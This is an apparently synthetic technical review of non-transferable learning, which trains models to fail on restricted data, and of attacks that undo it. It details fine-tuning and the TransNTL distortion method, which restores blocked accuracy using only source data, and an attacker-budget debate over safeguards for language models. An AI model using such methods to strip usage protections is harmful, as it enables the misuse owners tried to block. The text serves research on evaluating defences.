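# Why non-transferable learning does not survive fine-tuning

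## Pre-trained models, fine-tuning and the wish to block some uses

Non-transferable learning (NTL) is a family of methods for training a neural network to work well on one kind of data and badly on another. Many developers now start from a pre-trained model, which someone else has already trained on a large, general dataset, instead of training their own from scratch. They download it from a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. Fine-tuning costs little, including for people whose plans the model's owner would dislike. NTL is meant to stop them by building a failure into the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

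### What a classifier computes

Most work on NTL concerns image classifiers, which take a picture x and return one label from a fixed list. The network can be divided into two parts. The lower part, the feature extractor Φ, turns the picture into a vector, often a few hundred numbers long. The classifier head Ω turns that vector into one score per label, so the whole model is f(x) = Ω(Φ(x)). Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the model returns the label with the highest probability. Where the head begins is partly a matter of convention. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, puts three layers in the head, while fine-tuning experiments usually count only the last layer.

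The usual measure of how wrong a model is during training is cross-entropy loss. For one picture, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 at p = 0.9, 2.30 at p = 0.1 (equivalent to blind guessing among ten labels), and 6.9 at p = 0.001.

In gradient descent, the training program computes, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, or learning rate. Each step typically uses a batch of a few dozen to a few hundred pictures, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to a label's score is the predicted probability minus the true one (1 for the correct label, 0 for the rest), so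 the slope is steepest when the model is confidently wrong.

### Two kinds of digits

A domain is a kind of data, or formally a probability distribution over inputs and their labels. The standard small example is a pair of digit datasets, MNIST and SVHN. *Contrastive Domain Adaptation* (2021) describes MNIST as black-and-white handwritten digits and SVHN as coloured crops of house numbers from Google Street View, and calls the shift between them drastic. Both have the same ten labels, "0" to "9", with 60,000 training images in MNIST and 73,257 in SVHN.

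In NTL, the source domain is the data on which the owner wants the model to keep working, and the target domain is the data on which the owner wants it to fail. Some papers call the target domain the restricted or unauthorised domain.

Models lose accuracy across such a gap even when nobody intends it. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on MNIST in the ordinary way, it reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST and 33.3% on SVHN. Trained on SVHN, it reached 89.5% on SVHN and 52.0% on MNIST. The figures depend on the set-up. *Few-Shot Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Motiian, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reported 20.3% from MNIST to SVHN and 60.1% from SVHN to MNIST. Wang and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, which may account for some of the difference. In both studies a good deal of ability still carried over by accident, and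 NTL is meant to remove it.

### Why fine-tuning costs less than training from scratch

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared fine-tuning with training from scratch, which starts from random weights, for one network on a range of image datasets. To reach 90% of the best odds of a correct answer, fine-tuning took 1,151 steps on average and training from scratch took 19,531, about 17 times as many.

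Pre-training helps partly because a network trained on photographs already has detectors for edges and textures, which a new task can reuse. This suggests that a network starting from random weights should catch up if it trains for longer, and He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) found in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* that it does. After 180,000 training steps on COCO, a large object-detection dataset, their smaller network scored 36.8 from random weights and 40.3 from pre-trained ones. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.3 and 41.1.

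Feature reuse explains only part of the benefit of pre-training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) cut the target images into blocks and shuffled them. At the smallest block size, a single pixel, shuffling destroys every shape and leaves only the overall mix of pixel values. On photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage of pre-trained weights shrank as the blocks got smaller, but models that started from them still trained faster. *Transfusion* (2019), a study of medical images, traced some of the speed-up to pre-trained weights having a better scale than random ones.

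Neyshabur and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changes the weights relatively little and keeps them within one region of good solutions. On clip art, a fine-tuned network was at a distance of 157 from its pre-trained starting point, and two separately fine-tuned networks were 178 apart, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. Accuracy held up all along the straight line between the weights of two fine-tuned networks, but collapsed between those of two networks trained from scratch.

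Pre-training saves data as well as training steps, and the two savings are separate. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured the saving in data by estimating how much data a network of the same size, trained from scratch, would need to reach the same loss. They found that pre-training in effect multiplies the fine-tuning dataset.

Recent theory helps explain, at least for very simple models, why fine-tuning can need less data than training from scratch. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a problem in which the learner must find which s of d possible inputs matter. Without prior knowledge, the number of samples needed grows roughly like s·log(d/s). If pre-training has already found all but m of the relevant inputs, with the right signs and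 no false ones, about s + m·log(d) samples suffice in the noise-free case, because the learner only has to search for the missing inputs. With d = 10,000, s = 50 and m = 5, and ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number of samples from about 265 to 96. Given enough data, fine-tuning in this model also corrects relevant inputs inherited with the wrong sign. This suggests that fine-tuning may also repair networks that an owner has spoiled on purpose, although a linear model is much simpler than an image classifier.

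Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove something similar for a small nonlinear network that has learned every feature of a task except one. The number of samples needed to learn the last feature grows with the input dimension and does not depend on how many features the network already has. The same number is not enough when training starts from random weights. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, add that a better pre-trained model further reduces the number of samples needed.

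Fine-tuning on a handful of examples can still give poor results. Motiian and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary, unprotected digit networks on one to seven labelled images per class (10 to 70 images in all). From SVHN to MNIST, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 65.5% with one image per class and 75.4% with seven. From MNIST to SVHN, it rose from 20.3% to 29.7% and then 39.1%, which is still poor. *Label Efficient Learning of Transferable Representations across Domains and Tasks* (2017) reports a harder test, in which a network trained on the street-number digits 0 to 4 had to learn the handwritten digits 5 to 9 from few labels. Fine-tuning was only marginally better than training from scratch in that test.

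The advantage of fine-tuning also fades as data becomes plentiful. On a dataset of 100 aircraft types, Kornblith and colleagues found that training from scratch performed as well as fine-tuning once there were 1,600 images, or 16 per type.

Training from scratch is therefore the baseline for judging any protection. Anyone with labelled target data can ignore the released model and start from random weights, so no change to that model can leave them worse off than training from scratch. In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) treat this baseline as the attacker's worst case. They count fine-tuning a protected model as a partial success for the attacker if it beats the baseline but falls short of what the unprotected model would have given.

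### Three ways to fine-tune

Anyone who fine-tunes a network chooses whether to keep the old head and which weights to update. Deng and colleagues tested three combinations of these choices, and later experiments on NTL have largely used the same three. The table gives their results for an unprotected network. They pre-trained it on ten easy ImageNet classes, then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles.

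| Strategy | Head at the start | Weights that training changes | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model as it is | Released head | All | 84.8% |
| New head, whole model trained | Random | All | 85.1% |
| New head, rest frozen | Random | Head only | 44.5% |
| From scratch, for comparison | Random | All | 62.7% |

Keeping the old head makes sense when the labels carry over, as they do between the two collections of digits. Otherwise the old head is of little use, and a new one takes very little compute to train because it is a single layer. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025), a survey and benchmark of the field, adds a fourth variant that trains the old head and freezes the rest.

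Training only a new head looks weak in the table, but its ranking depends on the amount of data. With 47 to 800 images in total, Kornblith and colleagues found that a linear classifier on frozen features matched or beat fine-tuning the whole network. On the full datasets, fine-tuning won in 179 of 192 comparisons. Someone with very little target data may well do best by keeping the feature extractor frozen.

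Training a new linear head on a frozen feature extractor is also a way to test the features, called linear probing. A linear layer can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so high probe accuracy on the target domain shows that the features still separate the target classes, even if the released head performs badly. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the features lack this information, because it may be present in a form that one linear layer cannot extract. The probe may also need more training. The 44.5% in the table was up from 41.8% five epochs earlier and still rising.

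### Why an owner would want a model to fail

Wang and colleagues proposed NTL as a way to protect intellectual property, and one of the two uses they had in mind was ownership verification. The owner adds a faint pattern to ordinary images and makes the patterned images the target domain. In their experiments, the pattern slightly reddened every pixel whose row or column number is even. An NTL model for MNIST scored 98.9% on plain digits and 10.2% on patterned ones, while an ordinary model scored 99.5% on both. An owner who suspects that a rival's product is a stolen copy can feed it patterned images and see whether its accuracy drops sharply.

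In the other use, which Wang and colleagues call applicability authorization, images with the pattern become the source domain and everything else becomes the target domain, so the model works only on data that the owner has marked. On MNIST, accuracy was 98.5% with the pattern and 11.6% without it. They also imagine a company that trains a recommendation system on adults' data and wants to prevent its use on teenagers.

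A third purpose, with the highest stakes, is to prevent misuse. Deng and colleagues worry about classifiers that infer sexual orientation or race from photographs of faces, and about image generators that people adapt to produce sexually explicit or violent pictures. An owner might want to stop a model from inferring race from faces but leave other face-related tasks intact. Hong and colleagues extend the idea to language models, with harmless requests as the source domain and harmful ones as the target domain.

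Fine-tuning is a greater threat to blocking a use than to protecting an ownership mark, because it requires labelled target data. A thief who wants to erase an ownership mark does not normally know the pattern, and so has no target data to train on. Someone who wants to infer race from faces probably has labelled faces already or can collect them.

NTL does make models fail on forbidden data. Wang and colleagues cut the accuracy of their MNIST model on street-number digits from 33.3% to 13.1%, close to blind guessing, while lowering accuracy on MNIST itself by only one percentage point. But they measured this before any further training, and anyone who holds the weights can keep training the model. Deng and colleagues wrote that an NTL model becomes a good one after fine-tuning on "only a few samples from the target domain". That claim needs checking, because a few samples did little for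 unprotected digit networks. A short training run may be enough to make the model succeed on forbidden data, and the question is how short that run is and whether an owner can make it as long as training from scratch.

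## What non-transferable learning trains a model to do

A model is non-transferable if, at its released weights, it does about as well as an ordinary model on the source domain and much worse than an ordinary model on the target domain. Hong and colleagues judge NTL methods by these two criteria, using a network trained only on source data as the ordinary model. Their benchmark then averages source accuracy and target error into a single score. A model with 90% accuracy on the source and 10% on the target, which is 90% error, scores (90 + 90)/2 = 90.

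With ten equally common classes, a target accuracy near 10% is no better than blind guessing and is usually considered complete success. But a model can score poorly on the target domain and still distinguish its classes perfectly, because accuracy only measures how often the final answers are correct. For example, a model that answered "4" to every 3, "5" to every 4 and so on would score 0%, but anyone who noticed the pattern could recover the correct answers by subtracting one.

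### The loss, term by term

The loss in the original method starts with an ordinary term, L_S, the average error on labelled source pictures. Wang and colleagues measure error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a label that is certain, the divergence from label to prediction equals the cross-entropy, −log p. (They print the two distributions in the opposite order, which would make the divergence infinite for almost any prediction, so the arithmetic below uses the cross-entropy.)

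A first version of the method subtracts the same error measured on target pictures, L_T:

L = L_S − min(β, α · L_T), with α = 0.1 and β = 1.0.

Because training lowers L, the minus sign makes it raise the target error. −log p has no upper limit, so without the cap β, training could keep lowering L by making target predictions ever worse, at the expense of the source. Once α · L_T reaches 1.0, the second term becomes constant and stops affecting the weights. With these constants, this happens at L_T = 10, when the model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.00005.

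Wang and colleagues saw that this version might only make the classifier head Ω sensitive to the domain and leave the feature extractor Φ much as it was. Source and target pictures would then still have similar features, and an attacker could easily restore target performance by fine-tuning the head "with a small number of labeled target samples". The paper that introduced NTL thus already described the attack that later work found so damaging. To counter it, Wang and colleagues added a second quantity to the loss, the distance between source and target features.

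That distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two clouds of points. The similarity of two feature vectors z and z′ is k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. MMD adds the average similarity within the source cloud to the average similarity within the target cloud, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the clouds:

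MMD = E[k(source, source′)] + E[k(target, target′)] − 2 · E[k(source, target)].

Suppose each feature vector is a single number, with source features at 0 and 0.5 and target features at 2 and 2.5. The average similarity within either domain, counting each point's similarity to itself, is 0.889. The average across the domains is 0.036, so MMD is 0.889 + 0.889 − 2 × 0.036 = 1.71. If the target features were also at 0 and 0.5, all the averages would be equal and MMD would be zero. The largest possible value is 2, for domains that are far apart and whose features have each collapsed to a single point.

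The full NTL loss multiplies the target error by this distance:

L = L_S − min(β, α · L_T · D), where D = min(β′, α′ · MMD).

Both scaling factors are 0.1 and both caps are 1.0. With the features above, a model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on source pictures and 0.001 on target pictures has L_S = 0.105, L_T = 6.91 and D = 0.1 × 1.71 = 0.171. The subtracted term is 0.1 × 6.91 × 0.171 = 0.118, so L = 0.105 − 0.118 = −0.013.

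If the two domains had identical features, D would be zero and L would be 0.105, however wrong the target predictions were. If the features stayed apart but the model gave the correct label of each target picture a probability of 0.9, L would be 0.104. A low loss therefore requires both wrong target predictions and separate features. Because the target error is multiplied by D, training pushes the model only weakly toward wrong target predictions until the features have begun to separate.

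Neither cap takes effect in this example. With a single similarity function, D cannot exceed 0.2, and the outer cap would take effect only at L_T = 50. In practice, Wang and colleagues use five similarity functions of different widths. If the values of these functions are added, MMD can reach 10, which is just enough for D to reach its cap.

The exact constants seem to matter little on easy data. With MNIST as the source and USPS (digits scanned from postal envelopes) as the target, Wang and colleagues varied α from 0.01 to 0.5. Target accuracy stayed between 14.2% and 14.5%, and source accuracy between 97.6% and 98.6%. Results varied more on VisDA, a set of object pictures, when the owner had no target data. Accuracy outside the source domain was 14.6% at α′ = 0.1 and 32.5% at α′ = 0.01.

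### The information-bottleneck argument

Wang and colleagues justify the loss with information theory. The mutual information I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing b reduces uncertainty about a. On the information-bottleneck view, a good representation z of a picture x keeps the information in x about the label y and as little else as possible. In particular, z should carry no information about a nuisance n, which is something that affects the picture but not its label. In NTL the nuisance is the domain, and the loss is designed to make I(z; n) large, whereas most research on transfer aims to make it small.

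Their Proposition 1 is the inequality

I(z; x) − I(z; y | n) ≥ I(z; n).

The proof uses the fact that the features z depend on the label y and the domain n only through the picture x, so they cannot carry more information about the pair (y, n) than about x. Hence I(z; x) ≥ I(z; y, n) = I(z; n) + I(z; y | n). From this the paper concludes that lowering I(z; y | n), the information about the label given the domain, helps to raise I(z; n), the information about the domain. But the inequality only gives I(z; n) an upper bound of I(z; x) − I(z; y | n), and I(z; n) need not rise when that bound does. With two equally large domains, I(z; n) cannot exceed one bit anyway, so raising the bound past one bit has no effect.

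According to Theorem 1, the features' information about the label, I(z; y), falls as the KL loss on the target domain rises. The proof assumes that the classes are balanced, that the predictions stay roughly balanced during training, and that the features contain no information about the true label beyond what the predicted label ŷ provides. The last assumption is strong. The network computes ŷ from z, so the features always hold at least as much information about the label as the prediction does, and usually more. A poor prediction therefore does not limit how much information the features contain. The model that adds one to every digit is a counterexample even at the output, because its predictions are balanced and its loss can be arbitrarily high, yet ŷ determines y completely.

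Theorem 2 concerns the distance term. If the two domains have equally many samples, spread symmetrically around their centres, and MMD grows without any of its three parts getting worse, then I(z; n) rises. Wang and colleagues also checked this on MNIST. They estimated I(z; n) by training a classifier to identify the domain from the features, and the estimate rose during non-transferable learning.

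The theorem is about n, though, and does not involve y. If the source digits form ten tight clusters of features and the target digits form another ten far away, the MMD between the two groups is large, but the features in each group still carry a lot of information about the digit. MMD also grows when each domain's features contract, which might move the target classes closer together, but they need not merge. Together the two theorems make it plausible that NTL produces features that reveal the domain, but they do not establish that target features lose the information needed for classification.

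### With and without target data

Target-specified NTL requires the owner to know the target domain and have a fair number of labelled pictures from it. Wang and colleagues used 8,000 from each domain. In their tests on all twenty ordered pairs of five digit datasets, target accuracy ended between 6.8% and 19.1%. It fell most when the source was MNIST-M, which places MNIST digits on varied backgrounds, and the target was plain MNIST. An ordinary network trained on MNIST-M scored 97.0% on MNIST, and the NTL network scored 11.7%. Accuracy on MNIST-M fell from 91.3% to 89.2%.

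An owner often cannot list every domain on which the model should fail, so source-only NTL uses only source data and generates a substitute target domain. Wang and colleagues do this with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces pictures and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. They first train the generator to imitate the source data. Then they freeze the discriminator and train the generator to move its pictures away from the source, as measured by MMD, while a cross-entropy term keeps each digit recognisable. They stop at five set distances, from 0.1 to 0.5, and freeze different parts of the generator to get four directions of change, so that the synthetic pictures surround the source data more evenly. These pictures then serve as the target domain in the NTL loss.

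Training with generated pictures was nearly as effective as training with real target data on the pair from MNIST-M to MNIST, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 14.7%. Results on other pairs were less consistent. For a network trained on SYN-D, a set of synthetic digits with noisy backgrounds, accuracy on MNIST fell from 60.4% to 39.2%, whereas the target-specified version had lowered it to 10.7%. This is probably because none of the generated pictures looked enough like MNIST, whose digits have plain backgrounds.

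### What later methods do to the target

Later methods keep the source term and differ mainly in how they reduce accuracy on the target. CUTI-domain, introduced in *Model Barrier* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), still pushes predictions away from the true label but drops the feature distance, MMD. *Model Barrier* argues that MMD ignores classes and so lowers source accuracy somewhat. CUTI-domain instead builds an intermediate "isolation" domain from target pictures, whose features are given the average level and spread of the source features at each of five stages of the network. Each picture keeps its content but takes on the source's style. Training alternates between epochs that raise the error on this intermediate domain and epochs that raise it on the target.

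On four datasets of digits, CUTI-domain lowered target accuracy by an average of 55.9 points and source accuracy by 0.13 points, compared with 46.5 and 1.30 points for the original NTL. The gap in target accuracy is somewhat overstated, because the NTL figures come from the earlier paper, where the ordinary networks started with lower target accuracy. In the source-only setting, where the same team ran both methods, target accuracy fell by 53.5 points with CUTI-domain and 51.2 with NTL. CUPI-domain, a later refinement, also maximises the KL divergence from the true label.

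Maximising an error can make training unstable, and using a fixed wrong label avoids this by giving the model something definite to learn. Domain-Specified Optimization (DSO), from Wang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Specified Optimization for Deployment Authorization*, uses wrong labels and needs no target data. According to Hong and colleagues, the wrong label can be as simple as y + 1. The objective in *Appendix of Domain Specified Optimization* (2023) adds a second loss to the ordinary source loss. This second loss reweights the source pictures within a set statistical distance, so that each reweighting represents one possible shifted domain, and trains the model towards the wrong labels on the worst of them. A variant for owners with some target pictures alters the model's own predictions on those pictures and uses the result as labels. If training with y + 1 succeeded perfectly,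 anyone could repair the model by subtracting one from its predictions.

UNTL does the reverse of CUTI-domain by separating the source and target features without using target labels. In *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, Zeng and Lu (2022) applied it to BERT, a language model, on a task that sorts the relationship between two sentences into one of three classes. Their domains were five genres of text, such as fiction and travel writing. The loss combines cross-entropy on the source, a capped MMD term, and the error of an extra classifier that learns to use the features to distinguish the source genre from the target genre.

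Target accuracy fell to between 32.6% and 40.0%, where guessing gives 33.3%. The largest fall was from 80.4% to 34.6%, with travel writing as the source and government documents as the target. Average source accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 77.4%. The original NTL, which does use target labels, performed about the same on this task, so separation alone was enough to make the released model fail.

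Zeng and Lu report that the model tends to give every target input the same label, so its accuracy could still be high if most target examples had that label. They explain the method with a classic bound, in which target error is at most source error plus half of a measure of the difference between the domains, plus a constant. Separating the features loosens this bound, but as with Proposition 1, a looser upper bound permits a high error without causing one. The evidence that the error does rise comes from the experiments.

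Zeng and Lu also wanted paying customers to be able to use the target domain, so they trained a small "key" together with the model. One version of the key is an adapter that transforms the input before the network processes it. It has 99,000 parameters, about 0.09% as many as BERT. With the adapter, average target accuracy rose from 36.1% to 74.4%, which shows that a network can fail on a domain and still contain nearly everything needed to succeed on it. The result doesn't measure how hard an attack would be, because an attacker doesn't have the key and the owner trained the model to respond to it.

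H-NTL places the strictest requirement on the features. *Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a wildlife park that wants a classifier for camels and sheep that a zoo cannot use. In the park, camels stand in desert and sheep on grass. A method that only separates the two domains statistically may learn to recognise desert and grass instead of the animals, and small changes in the pictures could then disrupt it.

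To remedy this, H-NTL splits each picture into content, which determines the label, and style, which determines the domain. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, learns one encoder for each. The NTL model then learns to reproduce the content code on source pictures and the style code on target pictures. The H-NTL paper defines an ideal, "optimal untransferability", in which target features are statistically independent of both the source features and the labels. A model that met this ideal would have no class information in its target features for a new head to use. H-NTL only approximates it, because the method assumes that style is at most weakly related to content in the target domain. In the example, the target style is the zoo setting, which barely helps to tell a camel from a sheep.

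### Results before any attack

Hong and colleagues ran several of these methods in one framework, using the same network (VGG-13) and tuning each method separately. The table gives source accuracy followed by target accuracy, in per cent, before any attack. STL10 and CIFAR10 are both sets of small photographs with ten classes. Office-Home and DomainNet have many more classes and span several visual styles, such as drawings and photographs.

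| Method | CIFAR10 and STL10 | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.2 / 65.7 | 66.4 / 36.9 | 45.6 / 9.9 |
| NTL | 83.9 / 9.9 | 64.8 / 32.4 | 7.6 / 1.4 |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1 / 10.7 | 56.7 / 17.8 | 14.0 / 2.0 |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0 / 11.3 | 11.6 / 2.3 | 0.8 / 0.3 |
| H-NTL | 87.2 / 9.9 | 51.1 / 17.0 | 33.3 / 2.1 |

On the ten-class photographs, every method works as intended. On Office-Home, NTL barely lowers target accuracy, and CUPI-domain lowers it by ruining the model for the source as well. On DomainNet, H-NTL is the only one of the four that keeps most of its source accuracy. The near-perfect results on digits are therefore a poor predictor of performance on harder data, even without an attacker.

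The results are still uneven with larger pre-trained models. *Authorize-on-Demand* (2026) reports results for target-specified NTL on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. The data are pictures of office objects from three sources: Amazon product pages, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. With Amazon as the source domain, accuracy on the SLR pictures fell from 87.5% to 10.0%. With the webcam as the source, it fell only from 92.5% to 91.3%. The similarity between webcam and SLR pictures does not explain this small drop on its own, because accuracy fell from 98.8% to 8.8% in the opposite direction, from SLR to webcam.

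### Every term is evaluated at the released weights

Where NTL does work, the loss controls one point in the space of possible weights. Write θ for the released weights. The owner chooses θ to minimise

L_S(θ) − min(β, α · L_T(θ) · D(θ)).

An attacker with labelled target data starts from θ and computes θ₁ = θ − η∇L_T(θ), then θ₂ from θ₁, and so on. The owner's loss does not include the target loss after these updates, L_T(θ₁), L_T(θ₂) and so on, or any term for how fast the target error falls. The losses used by CUTI-domain, DSO, UNTL and H-NTL also lack these terms, regardless of how each method treats the target domain. SOPHON is an exception because it simulates the attacker's updates during training.

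Wang and colleagues' tests had the same gap, since they left out the attack they had warned about, fine-tuning on a few correctly labelled target samples. They did try six ways of removing an ownership mark from their models, including fine-tuning for 200 epochs on 30% of the training set, and the mark survived all of them. Of the eleven methods that Hong and colleagues tabulate, only three were introduced with any test against an attacker who has target data.

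Two networks can have the same NTL loss at release but differ greatly in how far their weights must move before target accuracy returns. One may need only a new last layer, while the other may have to relearn its features from scratch. Minimising the loss does not favour the second network over the first.

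## What an attacker is assumed to have

Whether a protected model resists attack depends on what the attacker has. Security researchers call a description of the attacker a threat model. For NTL, it covers the attacker's access to the weights, type of data, number of labels, amount of computation, knowledge of the defence, and goal.

### Weights, knowledge and goal

*Non-transferable Pruning* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2024) assumes the attacker has full control of the network, including its structure and every weight. In the paper's example, a company sells a smart camera containing a face-recognition network, and a buyer copies the network and fine-tunes it to make deepfakes. The attacker could also be a dishonest administrator of a cloud server, or an outsider who extracts the model.

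According to Ding and colleagues, earlier NTL work mostly assumed that attackers have limited access to the weights. That description does not quite fit the work of Wang and colleagues, whose attacker could retrain the whole network but had no labelled target data.

Deng and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the model is protected with their method and can respond with any fine-tuning strategy. This is a sensible default, because NTL researchers publish their methods and often their code. An informed attacker can try several learning rates, replace the head, or first rewrite the weights in an equivalent form that is easier to train.

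The attacker wants high accuracy on the target domain. Someone who wants to infer race from faces, for example, does not care whether the network can still do its original job, so an attack can fully succeed even if it ruins source accuracy.

### Samples and steps

The sample budget is the number of labelled target examples the attacker has, and the step budget is the number of weight updates the attacker can make. A small sample budget can go with a large step budget, because training can reuse the same examples many times. The same distinction applies to attacks with source data. In the ownership-mark tests by Wang and colleagues, the attacker had 2,400 of the 8,000 training pictures (30%). With batches of 32, one epoch is 75 updates, and the full 200 epochs are 15,000. A single pass through 10,000 examples at the same batch size uses about four times as much data but takes 313 updates,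 about 2% as many.

In 2024, Rosati and colleagues tested a defence for language models against attacks that made one pass through 10,000 examples. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What attack budget are you imagining defending against?* called this tiny compared with pre-training, and one of the researchers agreed that the attacks were "baby" sized. The commenter suggested planning for attackers to spend at least $1 million if they are the open-source community, and 1% to 10% of the cost of training from scratch if they are a state or a large terrorist group. The commenter saw no promising way to stop a state or a large terrorist group.

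Ding and colleagues vary the sample budget. They fine-tune the released network on target datasets of increasing size, train another network from scratch on each one, and plot both accuracies against the number of samples on a logarithmic scale. Their measure of transferability, SLC-AUC (area under the sample-wise learning curve), is the signed area between the two curves. It is positive if the released network helps overall and negative if it hinders.

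A single area can hide an advantage for the attacker, though. Suppose fine-tuning is 20 points better than training from scratch with 100 to 1,000 pictures, and 20 points worse with 1,000 to 10,000. The two ranges are equally wide on a logarithmic scale, so the gain and loss cancel and the area is zero. Yet an attacker with 300 pictures gains 20 points by fine-tuning, and an attacker with 3,000 loses nothing, because they can train from scratch instead.

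### When an attack succeeds

Judging an attack requires three target accuracies, ideally with the same examples and the same number of updates: A_p for the fine-tuned protected network, A_u for the fine-tuned unprotected one, and A_s for a network trained from scratch. In these terms, the partial success that Deng and colleagues describe is an A_p between A_s and A_u. At A_s or below the attack fails, and at A_u or above it fully succeeds. The share of the pre-training advantage that the attacker recovers is

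(A_p − A_s) / (A_u − A_s).

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, A_u was 84.8% and A_s was 62.7%. A protected network that reached 75% would have given the attacker 12.3 of the possible 22.1 percentage points above A_s, or 56%. A rise from 10% to 60% would have been large but still a failure for the attacker, because training from scratch reached 62.7%.

An attacker without target labels cannot train from scratch on the target domain, so this case needs different baselines. The upper baseline is an ordinary network trained only on source data. The lower baseline is whatever model the attacker could train on their own source data, or random guessing if they have none.

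### Source data only

An attacker with only source data is often a legitimate user. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* that any authorised user with access to the model and authorised data can try this attack.

Wang and colleagues tried six early attacks of this kind to remove an ownership mark. Two fine-tuned the whole network on 30% of the source data, one of them after replacing the head. A third also adjusted the learning rate according to each weight's importance. A fourth added an equal number of unlabelled pictures from other domains, using the network's own guesses as labels. The fifth wrote a new watermark over the old one, and the sixth deleted 70% of the weights. Across eight datasets, accuracy on the patterned pictures stayed between 9.1% and 16.3%.

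The target domain here was a copy of the source with a pattern added. Plain fine-tuning had little to correct because its loss included only the unpatterned pictures, which the network already classified well, so the gradient was small.

Hong, Shen and Liu (2024), in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, found a much more effective use of source data, which they call TransNTL. The attacker distorts source pictures with noise, speckle or blur and trains the network to give each distorted picture the same answer as the clean original. For a picture x with label y, the loss is roughly

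cross-entropy(f(x), y) + λ · max over distortions p of KL(f(p(x)), f(x)).

The maximum corresponds to the distortion that changes the predictions most. Before each update, the method also moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises this loss and computes the gradient there. This favours solutions that still work after small changes to the weights. The method uses no target images.

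The attacker had 10% of the source data, which is about 800 images with the data split from the original NTL experiments, or 80 per class when there are ten classes. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

| Source and target | Ordinary network | NTL, before and after attack | CUTI-domain, before and after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to other digits | 47.5 | 12.2 → 37.6 | 8.7 → 48.4 |
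| SVHN to other digits | 54.7 | 10.6 → 48.2 | 10.9 → 55.3 |
| CIFAR10 to STL10 | 68.5 | 10.1 → 49.7 | 9.9 → 62.3 |
| STL10 to CIFAR10 | 62.4 | 11.1 → 60.3 | 10.2 → 65.2 |
| VisDA, training to validation set | 34.0 | 5.5 → 22.5 | 10.3 → 31.2 |

Source accuracy fell by at most 4.6 points. CUTI-domain recovered more than NTL on every pair and sometimes did slightly better than the ordinary network. The ordinary network is a demanding comparison because it was trained on all the source data. The attacker's alternative, a network trained on the 800 pictures alone, would presumably do much worse.

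TransNTL also weakens ownership marks. On VisDA images with a pattern added, it raised the accuracy of a CUTI-domain network from 17.6% to 89.3%, compared with 94.0% for an ordinary network. The attacker did not need to know the pattern, so keeping it secret protects the mark less than one might expect.

### Why the repair spreads to the target

The owner trains on two sets of pictures, and the loss does not specify how the network should treat any others. Hong, Shen and Liu found that protected networks also fail on many of these other pictures. With MNIST as the source and MNIST-M as the target, they added moderate noise to the MNIST digits. An ordinary network still scored 95.6%, but the NTL network scored 66.1% and the CUTI-domain network 9.1%. On SVHN, which the owner had not used, the ordinary network scored 37.9%, the NTL network 12.3% and the CUTI-domain network 10.0%.

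With CIFAR10 as the source and STL10 as the target, the protected networks assigned all target pictures to a single class and tended to put noisy source pictures in it too. Their highest output score rose as the noise increased, whereas an ordinary network's fell. The protected networks seem to have learned a rule like "if the picture does not look like the source, give this one answer". Distorted source pictures trigger the same rule as target pictures, so training that weakens the rule on distorted source pictures also weakens it on target pictures. The attacker can get the correct labels for this training from the network itself, which still classifies the clean originals well.

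Hong, Shen and Liu attribute the pattern to the shape of the loss. Small changes to the weights sharply raise the loss on source pictures but hardly affect it on target pictures. They infer that the failure extends beyond the original task, though plots of the loss are only indirect evidence.

An ablation supports the account of the repair more directly. On CIFAR10 to STL10, fine-tuning an NTL network on clean source pictures left target accuracy at 10.1%. Adding the distorted pictures raised it to 44.8%, and the adjustment for small weight changes raised it further to 49.7%. The attacker had a third of the share of data that Wang and colleagues allowed, so knowing how the protection fails made more difference than having more data.

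The defence that Hong, Shen and Liu propose also tests the explanation. The owner trains the network from the start to treat distorted source pictures normally, which should leave the attacker nothing to repair. With this defence in place, TransNTL left target accuracy unchanged at 10.0% on CIFAR10 to STL10. On VisDA it still raised target accuracy from 7.0% to 23.6%, so the shared failure on distorted pictures cannot fully explain why the attack works there. An attacker who knows about this defence could also try other distortions.

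### TransNTL in a common benchmark

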